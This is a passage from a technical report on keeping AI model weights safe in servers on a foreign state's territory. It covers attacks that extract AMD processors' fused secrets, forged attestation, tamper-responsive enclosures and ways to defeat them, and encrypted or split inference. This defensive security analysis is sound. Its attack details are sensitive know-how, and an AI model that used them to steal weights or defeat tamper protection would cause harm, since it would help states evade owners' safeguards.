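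AMD replied that this was not a remote attack. According to Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*, Robert Buhren answered that an attacker did not have to tamper with any machine in the data center. Someone who had taken the secret from a processor elsewhere could attack remotely, unless the owner accepted only listed processors.

In August 2025 AMD published a notice on voltage faults against the EPYC 7272, a processor from the second of the three generations. According to the summary in Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), physical attacks are outside the threat model, and integrity checks in newer server processors may deter such faults. AMD treats the same method differently when it threatens PCs, and its *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* rates an attack on the TPM function of its security processor as high severity.

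Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got the fused secret from Milan, the Zen 3 server generation, using only software. They first exploited a flaw in the boot code that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but not from changing them, and they used this to work out the secret. AMD answered that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's updates since 2021 don't stop the attack, because nobody can change the boot code, which still accepts old, vulnerable firmware.

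### One chip or every chip of a model

After a single-chip break, the attacker has the secrets of only that chip and has to repeat the physical work on the next. A whole-model break exposes the secrets of every chip of the same hardware model, usually because they all run the same flawed code or share a key.

*There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that a software jailbreak published in September worked on practically any PlayStation 5 with firmware from version 7.00 to 13.60. Sony responded with updates that players had to install to keep using online features. The Nintendo Switch flaw was worse for its maker because it was in the boot code and could be fixed only in newly made chips.

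Bliss works on any original Xbox One, but someone has to open each console and attach equipment to it. A console maker can tolerate that, since few customers will bother. But this obstacle doesn't protect games, because a game is the same on every console, and a pirate who decrypts it on one can copy it for everyone.

If owners hear about a break that affects a whole processor generation, they can respond to it more easily than to a secret break of a single chip. AMD has a separate root key for each generation, so an owner can stop trusting Milan processors and send no more keys to any Milan server. But if a state secretly opens one processor from an otherwise secure generation, the owner has no reason to distrust that processor.

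### Why one chip's key may be enough

Weights are like the game in this respect. An owner can encrypt each server's copy with a different data key, but all the copies decrypt to the same numbers, so the state needs to fool the key service only once.

Under the designs now in use, a state that extracts the fused secret of one approved processor can forge an attestation report and collect the data key, as it could with a key stolen by TEE.fail. The fused secret stays useful longer than an attestation key stolen from memory because a firmware update does not change it. Only removing the processor from the approved list makes it useless.

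This also changes how long the chip has to resist attack. One set of weights may lose most of its value in a year or two, but a server may stay in use for five, and the state can use the same secret to obtain every new model the owner sends there. Protection that lasts three years would cover the first model but not the later ones.

Owners could make the state break more chips by dividing the keys to the weights among them. Suppose the key service dealt only with the AI chips, as in the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and always gave each of a server's eight chips only the key to its own eighth of the weights. The state would then need eight root secrets instead of one. If its method took a few hours per chip and left the chips working, this would take only a few extra days. But if the method ruined nine chips for each one it opened, the state would use up about 80 approved chips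 instead of ten.

The owner might notice the loss of 80 chips. Meta reported that faulty AI chips interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 148 times in 54 days, during which it used about 16,000 chips. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips would have about 90 such faults in the same period. Losing another 80 chips would nearly double that number, although ten would hardly stand out. A patient state could still make the larger loss harder to notice by spreading it over a year.

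### AMD's fixes and the Venice processors

AMD released fixes for a physical attack outside its threat model, in December 2025 for most of its server processors and in November for the newest ones. It did not publish its notice until August 2026, when it credited Muyan Shen with reporting the problem. A server with the fix sets a flag in its attestation report, so the owner of the weights can refuse keys to servers without the fix.

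AMD notes that the fix for Milan did not change the boot loader's version number. Since the attestation key depends on the version numbers, a key that a state extracted before the fix may remain valid after it. The state could also set the flag in a forged report. On every model, the fix does not protect a chip whose fused secret someone already has.

AMD's next server processors, called Venice, are due to ship from the last quarter of 2026. WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils 6th Gen EPYC "Venice" Server Processors with Zen 6 Architecture* mentions an improved root of trust and "mitigations against emerging physical and side-channel attacks", but does not name the attacks or explain how the mitigations work. The mitigations might include sensors for voltage faults, or only checks like the one AMD added after BadRAM. An owner has little reason to rely on them until AMD publishes the details or outsiders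 test the chips.

### What this means for AI chips

Shen and Qin published the clearest example of extracting a root secret from a data-center chip, but that chip was an ordinary processor. There is much less public evidence on AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most hardware security research deals with smart cards and microcontrollers, and that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips.

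AI chips should be harder to probe than the RP2350. Their circuits are smaller, with more layers of wiring above them, and the packaging is more complicated, so the right spot to probe is harder to find. Size does less to stop a voltage fault, because the attacker only has to disturb the small security processor at the right moment. Buhren and Krachenfels mention an NVIDIA patent for a circuit that would detect such faults by having separately powered parts of a chip monitor one another. They call it promising but warn that it might miss some faults. The patent also doesn't prove that NVIDIA's products contain the circuit.

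A lack of published attacks on an AI chip's root keys would be only weak evidence that the keys are safe. A server with eight AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so few university groups can afford to destroy any chips, and a state that extracted the keys would keep it secret. The lack of published attacks would be stronger evidence against software flaws like the one in Milan, since researchers can look for those without destroying chips.

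O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if it stops some relevant attackers but not others. Against a state with its own laboratories and hundreds of spare chips, server processors are at best tamper-resistant, and nobody has published tests that would justify a higher rating for AI chips.

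## Can a sealed enclosure destroy the keys before an intruder reaches them?

A state with spare chips can take as long as it wants to open one. Banks keep their keys in a sealed module that erases the keys when someone breaks in, which gives intruders much less time. IBM has sold such modules since 1997, as cards that plug into a server. Engineers have since tried to protect whole computers in the same way, and several groups now propose doing so for AI servers.

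### Evidence, response and erasure

The simplest protection is tamper evidence, such as a seal that tears or a coating that cracks. It lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has been inside, but it doesn't stop the intruder. A device with tamper response detects the intrusion itself and acts at once, usually by erasing its keys and data. Engineers call this zeroization.

Some designs destroy the chip as well as the keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, and a more experimental layer of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to ruin the circuits. An owner who only wants to prevent theft doesn't need to destroy the chip, because the owner still has the original weights at home.

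As well as erasing the data key, the module would have to wipe the unencrypted weights in HBM and the secret behind the attestation key. If that secret survived, the state could extract it later and use it to request the data key again. AMD's processors keep the secret in fuses, so a module would have to burn the remaining fuses to make it unreadable. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) mentions burning fuses as one of the responses available to an IBM module.

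FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. The table gives their main physical requirements.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | Erasure when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Erasure when someone pierces the enclosure from any side, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

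*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) quotes the public documents on a Level 3 module that Amazon uses for its cloud customers' keys. The module has a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys. A switch like that would not react to a thin drill coming through the side. Level 4 requires sensors that cover every side, and in 2025 Petrie and Aarne found only four products with that rating, all from IBM or Private Machines.

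### Inside a bank's security module

In IBM's first module, the 4758, a mesh of fine conducting lines surrounds the processor and memory and carries a small current. If a drill cuts a line or joins two of them, the resistance changes and a circuit inside erases the keys. A battery keeps this circuit working when someone unplugs the module.

*Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments* (2023) describes the module as also having temperature and voltage sensors. Cold memory keeps its contents after the power fails, so an intruder could freeze the module to defeat erasure that relies on cutting the power. Abnormal voltage can cause the kind of fault that broke AMD's security processor. Petrie and Aarne would add radiation and laser sensors, and would spread the sensors over several independent alarm circuits so that an intruder can't disable them all at one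 point.

If the battery runs out, the monitoring circuit has no record of what happened while it was off, so Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as tampering. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two layers of batteries for AI hardware. If someone removes the outer battery, a smaller inner one would keep the sensors running long enough for a routine replacement, and then trigger the erasure.

Staat and colleagues cite an analysis by the security engineer Ross Anderson, who found that the 4758 protected well against physical attacks. Its software was weaker. In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University showed that someone with the right permission and about 20 minutes' access could, without touching the mesh, make the module export its keys in a weakly encrypted form. A cheap circuit board could then crack them in about two days.

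Nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices, according to Petrie and Aarne. But the makers publish very little about their sensors, so outside researchers have had little to work with.

### Why speed rarely decides the race

Suppose the mesh is a centimeter above the memory and a drill advances a millimeter a second. The drill needs ten seconds to get from the mesh to the memory. The alarm circuit needs perhaps a millisecond to detect a broken line and a few millionths of a second to overwrite a 32-byte key, so it finishes in about 1/10,000 of that time.

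Wiping the weights takes a little longer, about 13 milliseconds for a Rubin chip. At 2,000 watts, that uses 26 joules, which capacitors inside the enclosure could store in case the intruder cuts the power first.

An intruder has to keep the alarm from triggering or the keys from being erased. A needle thinner than the gaps in the mesh might pass through without cutting a line. Someone who knows exactly where the alarm circuit is might disable it before it can act. Designers can make the sensors more sensitive, but then heat, vibration and aging cause more false alarms.

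### Radio waves and spinning meshes

A mesh around a whole server would be fragile and expensive, and technicians couldn't open it for repairs and seal it again. Staat and colleagues instead put antennas inside the metal case. One antenna sends a signal, which bounces around inside the case before it reaches another. Inserting a needle or moving a cable changes the echoes. The system compares each measurement with one taken in a trusted place and raises the alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

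To test this, the team drilled a grid of holes in the lids of two cases and had a robot lower needles through them. In an empty aluminum box, the system reliably detected needles only 0.1 millimeters thick once they were 16 millimeters deep. A running Dell server, with its fans and changing temperatures, was harder to protect. In a ten-day test, the team showed that the system could reliably detect needles 1 millimeter thick at a depth of 40 millimeters, almost halfway to the bottom of the 90-millimeter-high case.

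In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a desktop computer. They inserted a 0.3-millimeter needle to a depth of 20 millimeters at 250 positions. When the signal covered 7 gigahertz of the radio spectrum, the system detected every insertion. But a product that used so much spectrum might break radio regulations. With only 20 megahertz, the system missed 77.2% of the insertions, even at a favorable frequency.

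They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which a computer can switch between two states. With the narrow signal at the same frequency, the system then missed between 36% and 70% of the needles, depending on the pattern of the reflectors. An intruder with a copy of the computer could otherwise work out in advance how a needle changes the echoes, and transmit a false signal to hide the change. The panel makes this harder because it has about 18 billion billion possible patterns, and the intruder doesn't know which one the real computer is using.

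The perfect score with 7 gigahertz is less impressive than it looks. The team set the threshold at the largest difference they had measured without a needle, so the test could not produce a false alarm. If those 250 measurements varied at random, the next one would have about a 1 in 251 chance of exceeding it. A device that measured once a second would then raise a false alarm about every four minutes. A real product would need a higher threshold and would probably miss more needles.

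In 2021 Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann proposed an inertial security module, which can use less sensitive sensors because its mesh spins around the computer. An intruder has to stop the mesh or spin along with it to work on it. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any slowdown. At 1,000 turns a minute, a sensor 10 centimeters from the axis measures about 110 times the acceleration of gravity, and slowing the mesh by 1% lowers the reading by about 2%. The mesh can also have gaps that let cooling air through. They built a prototype from ordinary parts, but spinning a mesh around an AI rack, which can weigh more than a ton, would be a much larger project.

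### A key that depends on the enclosure

Some newer enclosures protect their keys without a battery by using the mesh as a physical unclonable function. At startup, the module computes a key from the mesh's pattern of capacitance (how much charge its lines can hold) and uses it to decrypt its other keys. As *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains, damage to the mesh changes the capacitance and so destroys the key. This works even if the module had no power during the attack.

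The pattern also drifts with temperature, so the module has to correct small errors before it computes the key. Heat can lock the owner out if the module corrects too few errors, but a module that corrects too many may also correct the errors caused by a very thin drill and still compute the key.

An enclosure like this could stop a state from opening a switched-off processor and reading the secret fused into it. The chipmaker would derive the secret from the enclosure's mesh instead of fusing it into the processor, so opening the enclosure would destroy the secret. Every mesh is different, so the state couldn't learn the secret from a spare server either.

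The enclosure helps less when the server is running, because the module has already computed its key and the weights are unencrypted in HBM. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the sensors could then switch to watching for damage. This would require a faster method than the one used at startup. Petrie and Aarne warn that computing the key from the enclosure might take seconds, whereas an active alarm can react in milliseconds.

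### Heat, repairs and false alarms in an AI rack

A bank's module draws a few tens of watts. One B200 chip gives off up to 1,200, so a rack of 72 produces up to about 86 kilowatts of heat. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C, the rack needs about two liters a second, which takes one pipe about 4 centimeters wide going in and another coming out. These pipes are more than a hundred times wider than the needles in the radio test on the desktop computer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and the fast links between chips as unsolved difficulties, because both have to cross the wall of the enclosure.

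Petrie and Aarne suggest circulating the cooling water in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger at the wall. The enclosure could also fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. For air-cooled servers, they propose a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool.

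Repairs are harder to accommodate. Meta had 148 interruptions from faulty AI chips in 54 days among about 16,000 chips, a rate of about 6% of chips a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 would have four or five faults a year. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing spare chips in with the others. If the owner needed 64 working chips, the eight spares would run out in less than two years, though they could last longer because a restart clears some faults. A small enclosure around each chip would waste less, but engineers would have to adapt it to every new chip design.

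False alarms could cost more than repairs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a low rate per chip causes trouble in a cluster of thousands. If an owner has 1,000 sealed servers and each has one false alarm every ten years, there will be 100 erasures a year, about two a week. The owner could quickly send the data key again, but can't be sure the alarm was false. A careful owner would retire the server, or have a trusted workshop examine it and install a new secret. At $400,000 a server, retiring 100 of them would cost $40 million a year, a tenth of what the fleet cost.

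A host state could also deliberately trigger false alarms with heat, vibration or short power cuts. If it kept this up for long enough, the owner might make the sensors less sensitive or stop investigating every alarm.

### Proposals for AI servers

RAND's scale for weight security has five levels, each for a stronger attacker. The Level 3 attacker is a team of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. The Level 4 attacker is a team of about 100 people with a year and up to $10 million. Level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

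*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns Level 5 into detailed requirements. The first draft, from March, assumes an attack by an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, several years to work and up to $1 billion. It requires tamper protection wherever the weights are unencrypted, including the AI chip's compute cores and memory, but it doesn't specify the method and mentions erasure only as a possible response. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

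*AI Security Priorities* describes a secure weight module, a special-purpose device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one sealed boundary. It would have no operating system and only a narrow interface for requests and answers. The paper treats FIPS 140-3 as only a foundation, because the standard was not written with states as the explicit adversary. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against states, and says the complete module is probably several years from production. The module would also need limits on its answers, since an attacker could use them to train an imitation of the model.

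Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would have a sealed processor check how the owner of an AI chip uses it, so that governments could verify agreements about AI. The possible attacker is therefore whoever holds the chip, which makes this design more relevant to a host state than most. For some uses, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently when it detects tampering. But they think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

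RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole facilities built for Level 5. They would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. RAND believes they can be built today with proven technology. The secure weight module needs years of development, so these facilities presumably depend more on controlling the site than on a new kind of chip enclosure. Because the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

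### When the guards work for the host state

The SL5 draft assumes that people at the site are loyal to the owner. The table shows what would happen to the draft's main physical measures if the host state controlled the site.

| Measure | With staff loyal to the owner | With the host state in control |
|---|---|---|
| Guards who answer alarms within 5 or 15 minutes | An intruder has only minutes | The guards let the state's technicians in |
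| Two vetted people present at all times | One traitor can't act alone | The state can give orders to both |
| Regular hardware inspections | Inspectors can find interposers and opened cases | The state decides when inspectors may enter |
| A hardware limit on outgoing data | Stealing the weights over the network takes too long | Technicians can rewire the limiter or carry out a drive |
| Shielded racks | Radio signals stay inside | The shielding works until someone opens the rack |
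| Tamper response around the AI chip | It supports the guards | It still works, but without any guards to support |

An enclosure only has to delay an intruder for a few minutes when guards are on their way, but on a host state's territory it has to withstand technicians who can spend weeks X-raying a server and planning where to drill. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, even at home, and they have not settled how to screen staff in international offices. Their draft also forbids connections to outside networks, so a developer could not use it unchanged for a public service abroad.

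The state's technicians would also have practiced on servers of their own. A tenth of the SL5 attacker's budget would buy 250 servers at $400,000 each. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects attackers to test their methods in secret on replicas and use only the methods that prove reliable on the real system. His design is for arms-control agreements between rival states, and he considers full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary unlikely in the near future, "if ever". He therefore wants cameras, sensors or guards of diverse backgrounds to watch the equipment the whole time it is in use.

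Still, unlike current servers, a sealed enclosure could wipe the HBM when a lease expired even if the state had paused the virtual machine, because its alarm circuit would have its own battery and clock. The circuit could also send the owner a signed message every few minutes to confirm that the enclosure is intact, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. The state could block the message and blame a broken cable, but the owner could then stop sending keys.

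If the host state allowed it, the owner could also post a few of its own people at the site. They could not keep soldiers out, but they could press a button that erased every server. Without automatic equipment, people are slow to destroy secret material. In 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Its crew had well under an hour to destroy the secret material on board, and a US investigation later found that they had not destroyed all of it. A button wired to the enclosures would erase the servers in less than a second, but someone would have to press it before the soldiers reached the room.

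Without such people, the owner has to rely on the state running out of attempts. Suppose a practiced attack works one time in five, and each failure erases a server. The state would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An owner of 1,000 sealed servers with 100 false alarms a year would probably not notice nine more erasures. To notice those nine, engineers would have to cut false alarms to a few a year across the fleet, and no published test of a sealed AI server shows that they can.

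## Can a model run while its weights stay encrypted or divided between countries?

The protections described so far all leave usable weights inside chips on the host state's territory. Two cryptographic methods avoid this. Homomorphic encryption lets a server run the model while the weights stay encrypted. Multi-party computation divides the weights among computers in different countries, which run the model together using parts that are meaningless on their own. With either method, the host state could take apart every machine at the site and still not learn the weights. But both methods are extremely slow, and most research on them focuses on protecting the user's text instead of the model.

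### A cipher that preserves arithmetic

Homomorphic encryption preserves arithmetic relations between numbers, which ordinary encryption destroys. Suppose the owner's secret key is 97, and each weight is encrypted by adding a random multiple of 97. A weight of 5 becomes 5 + 12 × 97 = 1,169, and a weight of 3 becomes 3 + 20 × 97 = 1,943. The server abroad receives only 1,169 and 1,943.

A user now sends the inputs 2 and 4, for which the model should compute 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22. The server does the same sum with the encrypted weights and gets 2 × 1,169 + 4 × 1,943 = 10,110. The owner divides this by 97 and keeps the remainder, which is 22. Multiplying the two encrypted weights also works, since 1,169 × 1,943 = 2,271,367, which leaves a remainder of 15, or 5 × 3.

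This toy cipher would be easy to break. Real ones use far larger numbers and add a small random error to each. The errors grow as the server calculates, so it must regularly run a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which lets it keep calculating without decrypting anything. CKKS, the cipher that most language-model systems use, can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers. The server has to approximate everything else, such as division, with long chains of additions and multiplications.

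### Why the key has to stay at home

The key that decrypts the answer also decrypts the weights. In a simplified example where the key is 97 and a weight is encrypted as 1,169, dividing 1,169 by 97 leaves the original weight, 5, as the remainder. If the key were in the host state, homomorphic encryption would protect the weights no better than disk encryption with the key left beside the disk. The owner therefore has to decrypt every result in its own country. *EI-DDLGN* (2026) explains that the server needs only evaluation keys, which let it compute on encrypted data but not read it.

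For a language model, the server would send the owner the encrypted scores of all possible next tokens. The owner would decrypt them, pick a token and send it back. Each token would require one round trip of perhaps 100 milliseconds, which is very little compared with the computation time.

The arrangement also gives the owner a reliable way to stop the service. The state can copy the encrypted weights and run them on its own machines, but it gets only encrypted answers. Once the owner stops decrypting them, the copies are useless, and the state has no unencrypted memory to freeze or probe.

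A state could try to misuse the owner's decryption service. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that homomorphic encryption does not by itself show that the server did the right calculation. The state could therefore submit 1,169, the encrypted form of the weight 5, as if it were a finished answer, and an owner who returned the raw result would reveal the weight. But an owner who returns only the chosen token reveals very little. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so extracting a trillion 8-bit weights this way would take at least 470 billion tokens.

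The state can also keep the encrypted weights and wait for someone to break the cipher. CKKS relies on lattice mathematics, like the post-quantum methods ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If someone broke it in ten years, the state would probably get only an obsolete model.

### Research on the opposite problem

In nearly all published systems, a user encrypts a prompt and sends it to a server that can read the weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that they do not protect the server's weights. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the weights confidential in *ROSETTA*, but only from the user.

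An owner with servers in a host state needs to encrypt the weights but could leave the prompt readable. This is possible, and *Volley Revolver* (2025) describes a way to run image-recognition networks without revealing either the images or the weights. Using this method for a large language model would make an already slow computation slower.

Encrypting the weights adds computation because nearly every multiplication after the first layer would then involve two encrypted numbers. *Fiona* (2026) explains that when the server can read the weights, such multiplications occur only in a few places, such as the attention step, where the model compares tokens with one another. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, so the simplest method of multiplying two ciphertexts takes four polynomial multiplications, instead of the two needed when one number is readable, and then a further step to shrink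 the result back to a pair. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the overhead substantial.

Storage is another difficulty. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In the form that CKKS calculations use, they take up 112 terabytes, according to Jayashankar and colleagues. Their software shrinks this more than a hundredfold by using the fact that many values repeat in a regular pattern. Encrypted values look random, so this method would not work on them. The owner could arrange the weights with fewer repeats, but then the server would have to do more calculation.

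Encryption also interferes with a common way of reducing computation. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router network sends each token through only a few of many blocks of weights. When a server computes on encrypted numbers, the router's choice is encrypted too, so the server has to run every block or have the owner decrypt the choice at every layer.

### Minutes per token

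Language-model inference has two stages. The server first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token at a time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the first stage on several kinds of AI chip. Yu and colleagues estimated the second stage by timing the parts of the computation separately. The table gives both sets of results for Llama-3-8B with readable weights and an encrypted prompt.

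| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Process a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Process a 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Write one token | One A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes |
| Write one token | Server processor, no AI chip | 2.3 to 2.5 hours |

The times depend heavily on the software. Fan and colleagues' open-source program took 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100. The approximations reduce quality only slightly, though. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, they made Llama-3-8B about 1.6% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

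Without encryption, an A100 can read the 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory in about 8 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to generate a token for one user. At 5.2 minutes per token, the homomorphic version is about 40,000 times slower. If an A100 costs $1.50 an hour to rent, each homomorphic token costs about 13 cents. An ordinary server also generates tokens for many users at once, so the difference in cost per token is larger than the difference in speed.

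A model with a trillion weights is 125 times as large as Llama-3-8B. If the time per token grew in proportion, the larger model would take about 11 hours to generate one token on a chip like the A100. The time spent on nonlinear steps, which is most of the total in these systems, should grow more slowly than the number of weights, but encrypting the weights would add time. These figures support the view of Pattern Labs and Anthropic that the method is still too immature.

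The software is improving quickly. THOR, a system published in 2025, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small older language model, on one A100. You et al. ran it in 24.6 seconds, about 24 times faster, on the same type of chip. Two more gains of that size would cut a 40,000-fold slowdown to about 70-fold. At that point, the owner of a small and very valuable model might become interested. Adding chips increases speed less than proportionally because the chips have to wait for one another. In tests by You et al., eight chips processed a prompt only about four times as fast as one.

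Researchers have designed chips for homomorphic encryption, but Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, knew of none on the market. Jayashankar and colleagues consider such chips impractical for now because they are expensive and need the most advanced manufacturing. Their own software, running on ordinary AI chips, matches the speed of one design, CraterLake, and comes within a factor of 4.4 of Cinnamon, a design that uses several chips. Even if special hardware cut the 5.2 minutes per token by a factor of 4.4, each token would still take 71 seconds.

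Homomorphic encryption would make it pointless for a host state to probe the memory, open the chips or forge an attestation report, because nothing at the site could decrypt the weights. At present, though, it would be far cheaper to run the model in the owner's own country.

### Splitting a matrix into two shares

Multi-party computation avoids most of the heavy arithmetic of homomorphic encryption but needs constant communication. Suppose the calculations go round like a clock, so that after 99 comes 0. The owner has a weight matrix with the rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), and splits it into two shares:

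| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Share in country A | 41, 88 | 15, 60 |
| Share in country B | 62, 17 | 87, 47 |

The owner picks country A's numbers at random, then chooses country B's so that each pair adds up to the corresponding weight. If sums wrap around at 100, for example, a weight of 3 can be split into 41 and 62, because 41 + 62 = 103, which counts as 3. Either share alone is a set of random numbers and gives no information about the weights, however much computing power its holder has.

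Suppose a user sends the inputs 4 and 1 to both countries. The original matrix would give 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 7 × 1 = 15. Country A multiplies its own share by the inputs and gets 52 and 20. Country B does the same and gets 65 and 95. The sums are 117 and 115, which count as 17 and 15. The two countries did the multiplication without exchanging any messages. This works because multiplying by known numbers and adding are linear operations, which can be done on each share separately.

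The countries can't add up their results before the next layer, because anyone who knew two different inputs and their results could solve for all four weights. The results therefore have to stay divided too, and the next layer has to multiply divided weights by divided numbers. Some of those products combine a number in country A with a number in country B. A standard technique from 1991 handles these products with one exchange of numbers hidden behind random masks, and *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. Sending a list of 8,192 numbers at 8 bytes each over a gigabit line takes about half a millisecond, plus the travel time.

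Nonlinear steps need more messages. A simple example is a step that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the clock arithmetic, let 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If country A holds 37 and country B holds 57, the sum is 94, which stands for −6. If country B holds 70 instead, the sum is 107, which wraps around to 7. Country A can't tell from its 37 whether to keep the number or replace it. The countries have to work out the sign together without revealing the number, and this can take many exchanges.

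### Forty seconds a token

Suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer needs five exchanges between the two countries, and each exchange takes 100 milliseconds. The exchanges then take 80 × 5 × 0.1 = 40 seconds per token, so an answer of 500 tokens would take more than five and a half hours. Faster chips wouldn't reduce this time, because it includes only the time messages spend traveling.

Some of the delay comes from the distance between chips, not from cryptography. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that when an ordinary model's matrices are split across AI chips, the chips have to synchronize twice per layer for every token. If the chips were in two countries 100 milliseconds apart, synchronization alone would take 16 seconds per token.

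Five exchanges per layer is also optimistic. Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of multi-party computation on BERT-Base, which has 12 layers. On a high-bandwidth connection with almost no delay, they took 1.3 and 5.2 seconds. With the same bandwidth and a 70-millisecond round trip, they took 33 and 182 seconds. The added time corresponds to about 38 round trips per layer for the faster kind and 210 for the slower. At those rates, an 80-layer model with 100-millisecond exchanges would need about 5 minutes per token with the faster kind and 28 minutes with the slower.

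The faster kind sends fewer messages because it uses large keys that a trusted party prepares in advance, and each key works only once. A single run of BERT-Base, which has only 110 million weights, uses up about 17 gigabytes of keys. The owner could act as the trusted party, but would have to keep sending keys for as long as the service ran.

Other work reports similar times. *PUMA* (2023) reported taking five minutes to generate a single token with LLaMA-7B. Zhu and colleagues use homomorphic encryption for linear steps and multi-party computation for nonlinear ones. On BERT-Base, their system was 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than systems that used homomorphic encryption alone, but its server can read the weights.

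An owner can shorten the delay by choosing countries that are close together. At 500 kilometers apart, a round trip takes about 5 milliseconds, so 400 exchanges would take 2 seconds. The owner can also process many requests together, since one message can carry numbers for all of them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, processing 128 inputs at once raised BERT-Base's throughput by 25 to 51 times. Such a model would still be too slow for conversation, but it might be usable for reports that can wait overnight.

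### Who holds the second share?

Multi-party computation protects the weights only if the holders of the shares do not collude. With two servers, a party that gets both shares can recover the weights by adding them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls at most one of the two servers, and that even this server follows the protocol. A host state might not follow it. Stronger protocols detect cheating but require more computation and communication.

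The safest place for the second share is the owner's own country, since the owner won't help the host state combine the shares. But each share is as large as the original weights, and its holder has to do multiplications with all of it for every token. The owner would therefore need at least as much computing power at home as it takes to run the whole model there, so using servers abroad wouldn't save any.

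The method therefore makes sense mainly when both shares are abroad, in two countries that distrust each other. The owner then depends on their relations staying bad. Even if they do, either country's intelligence service could steal the other's share by hacking the servers or bribing an administrator.

The owner can make theft harder by changing the shares regularly. If the owner adds new random numbers to one share and subtracts the same numbers from the other, the weights stay the same, but an old share no longer fits a new one. A state would then have to copy both shares between two changes. Copying country A's share in March and country B's in June would not reveal the weights if the shares had changed in between. The owner could also divide the weights among three or more countries so that the state would need every share, but each extra country adds to the messages the countries must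 exchange.

### Keeping a few layers at home

Some designs that need less computation leave part of the model readable to the host state and withhold the rest. In a split model, a few layers run on the owner's machines at home and the others abroad. Only the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers, cross the border.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a system like this, built to protect prompts. The layers that turn words into numbers and back stay on a trusted machine, and an untrusted cloud runs the middle layers. Each step takes a network round trip, but the system guesses upcoming tokens, so a step yields 1.2 to 1.3 tokens on average. At 100 milliseconds per round trip, the network adds about 80 milliseconds per token.

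However, an attacker in the cloud could recover about 59% of the prompt's tokens from the activations when two layers ran on the trusted machine, and still about 35% when eight did.

Protecting weights is harder, because the host state keeps everything it is given. If the owner keeps 8 of 80 layers in its own country, the state has about 90% of the weights and needs only a substitute for the rest. It can pose as a customer, send its own prompts and record the activations that arrive from the owner's first layers. Those prompts and activations give it matching inputs and outputs for the missing part.

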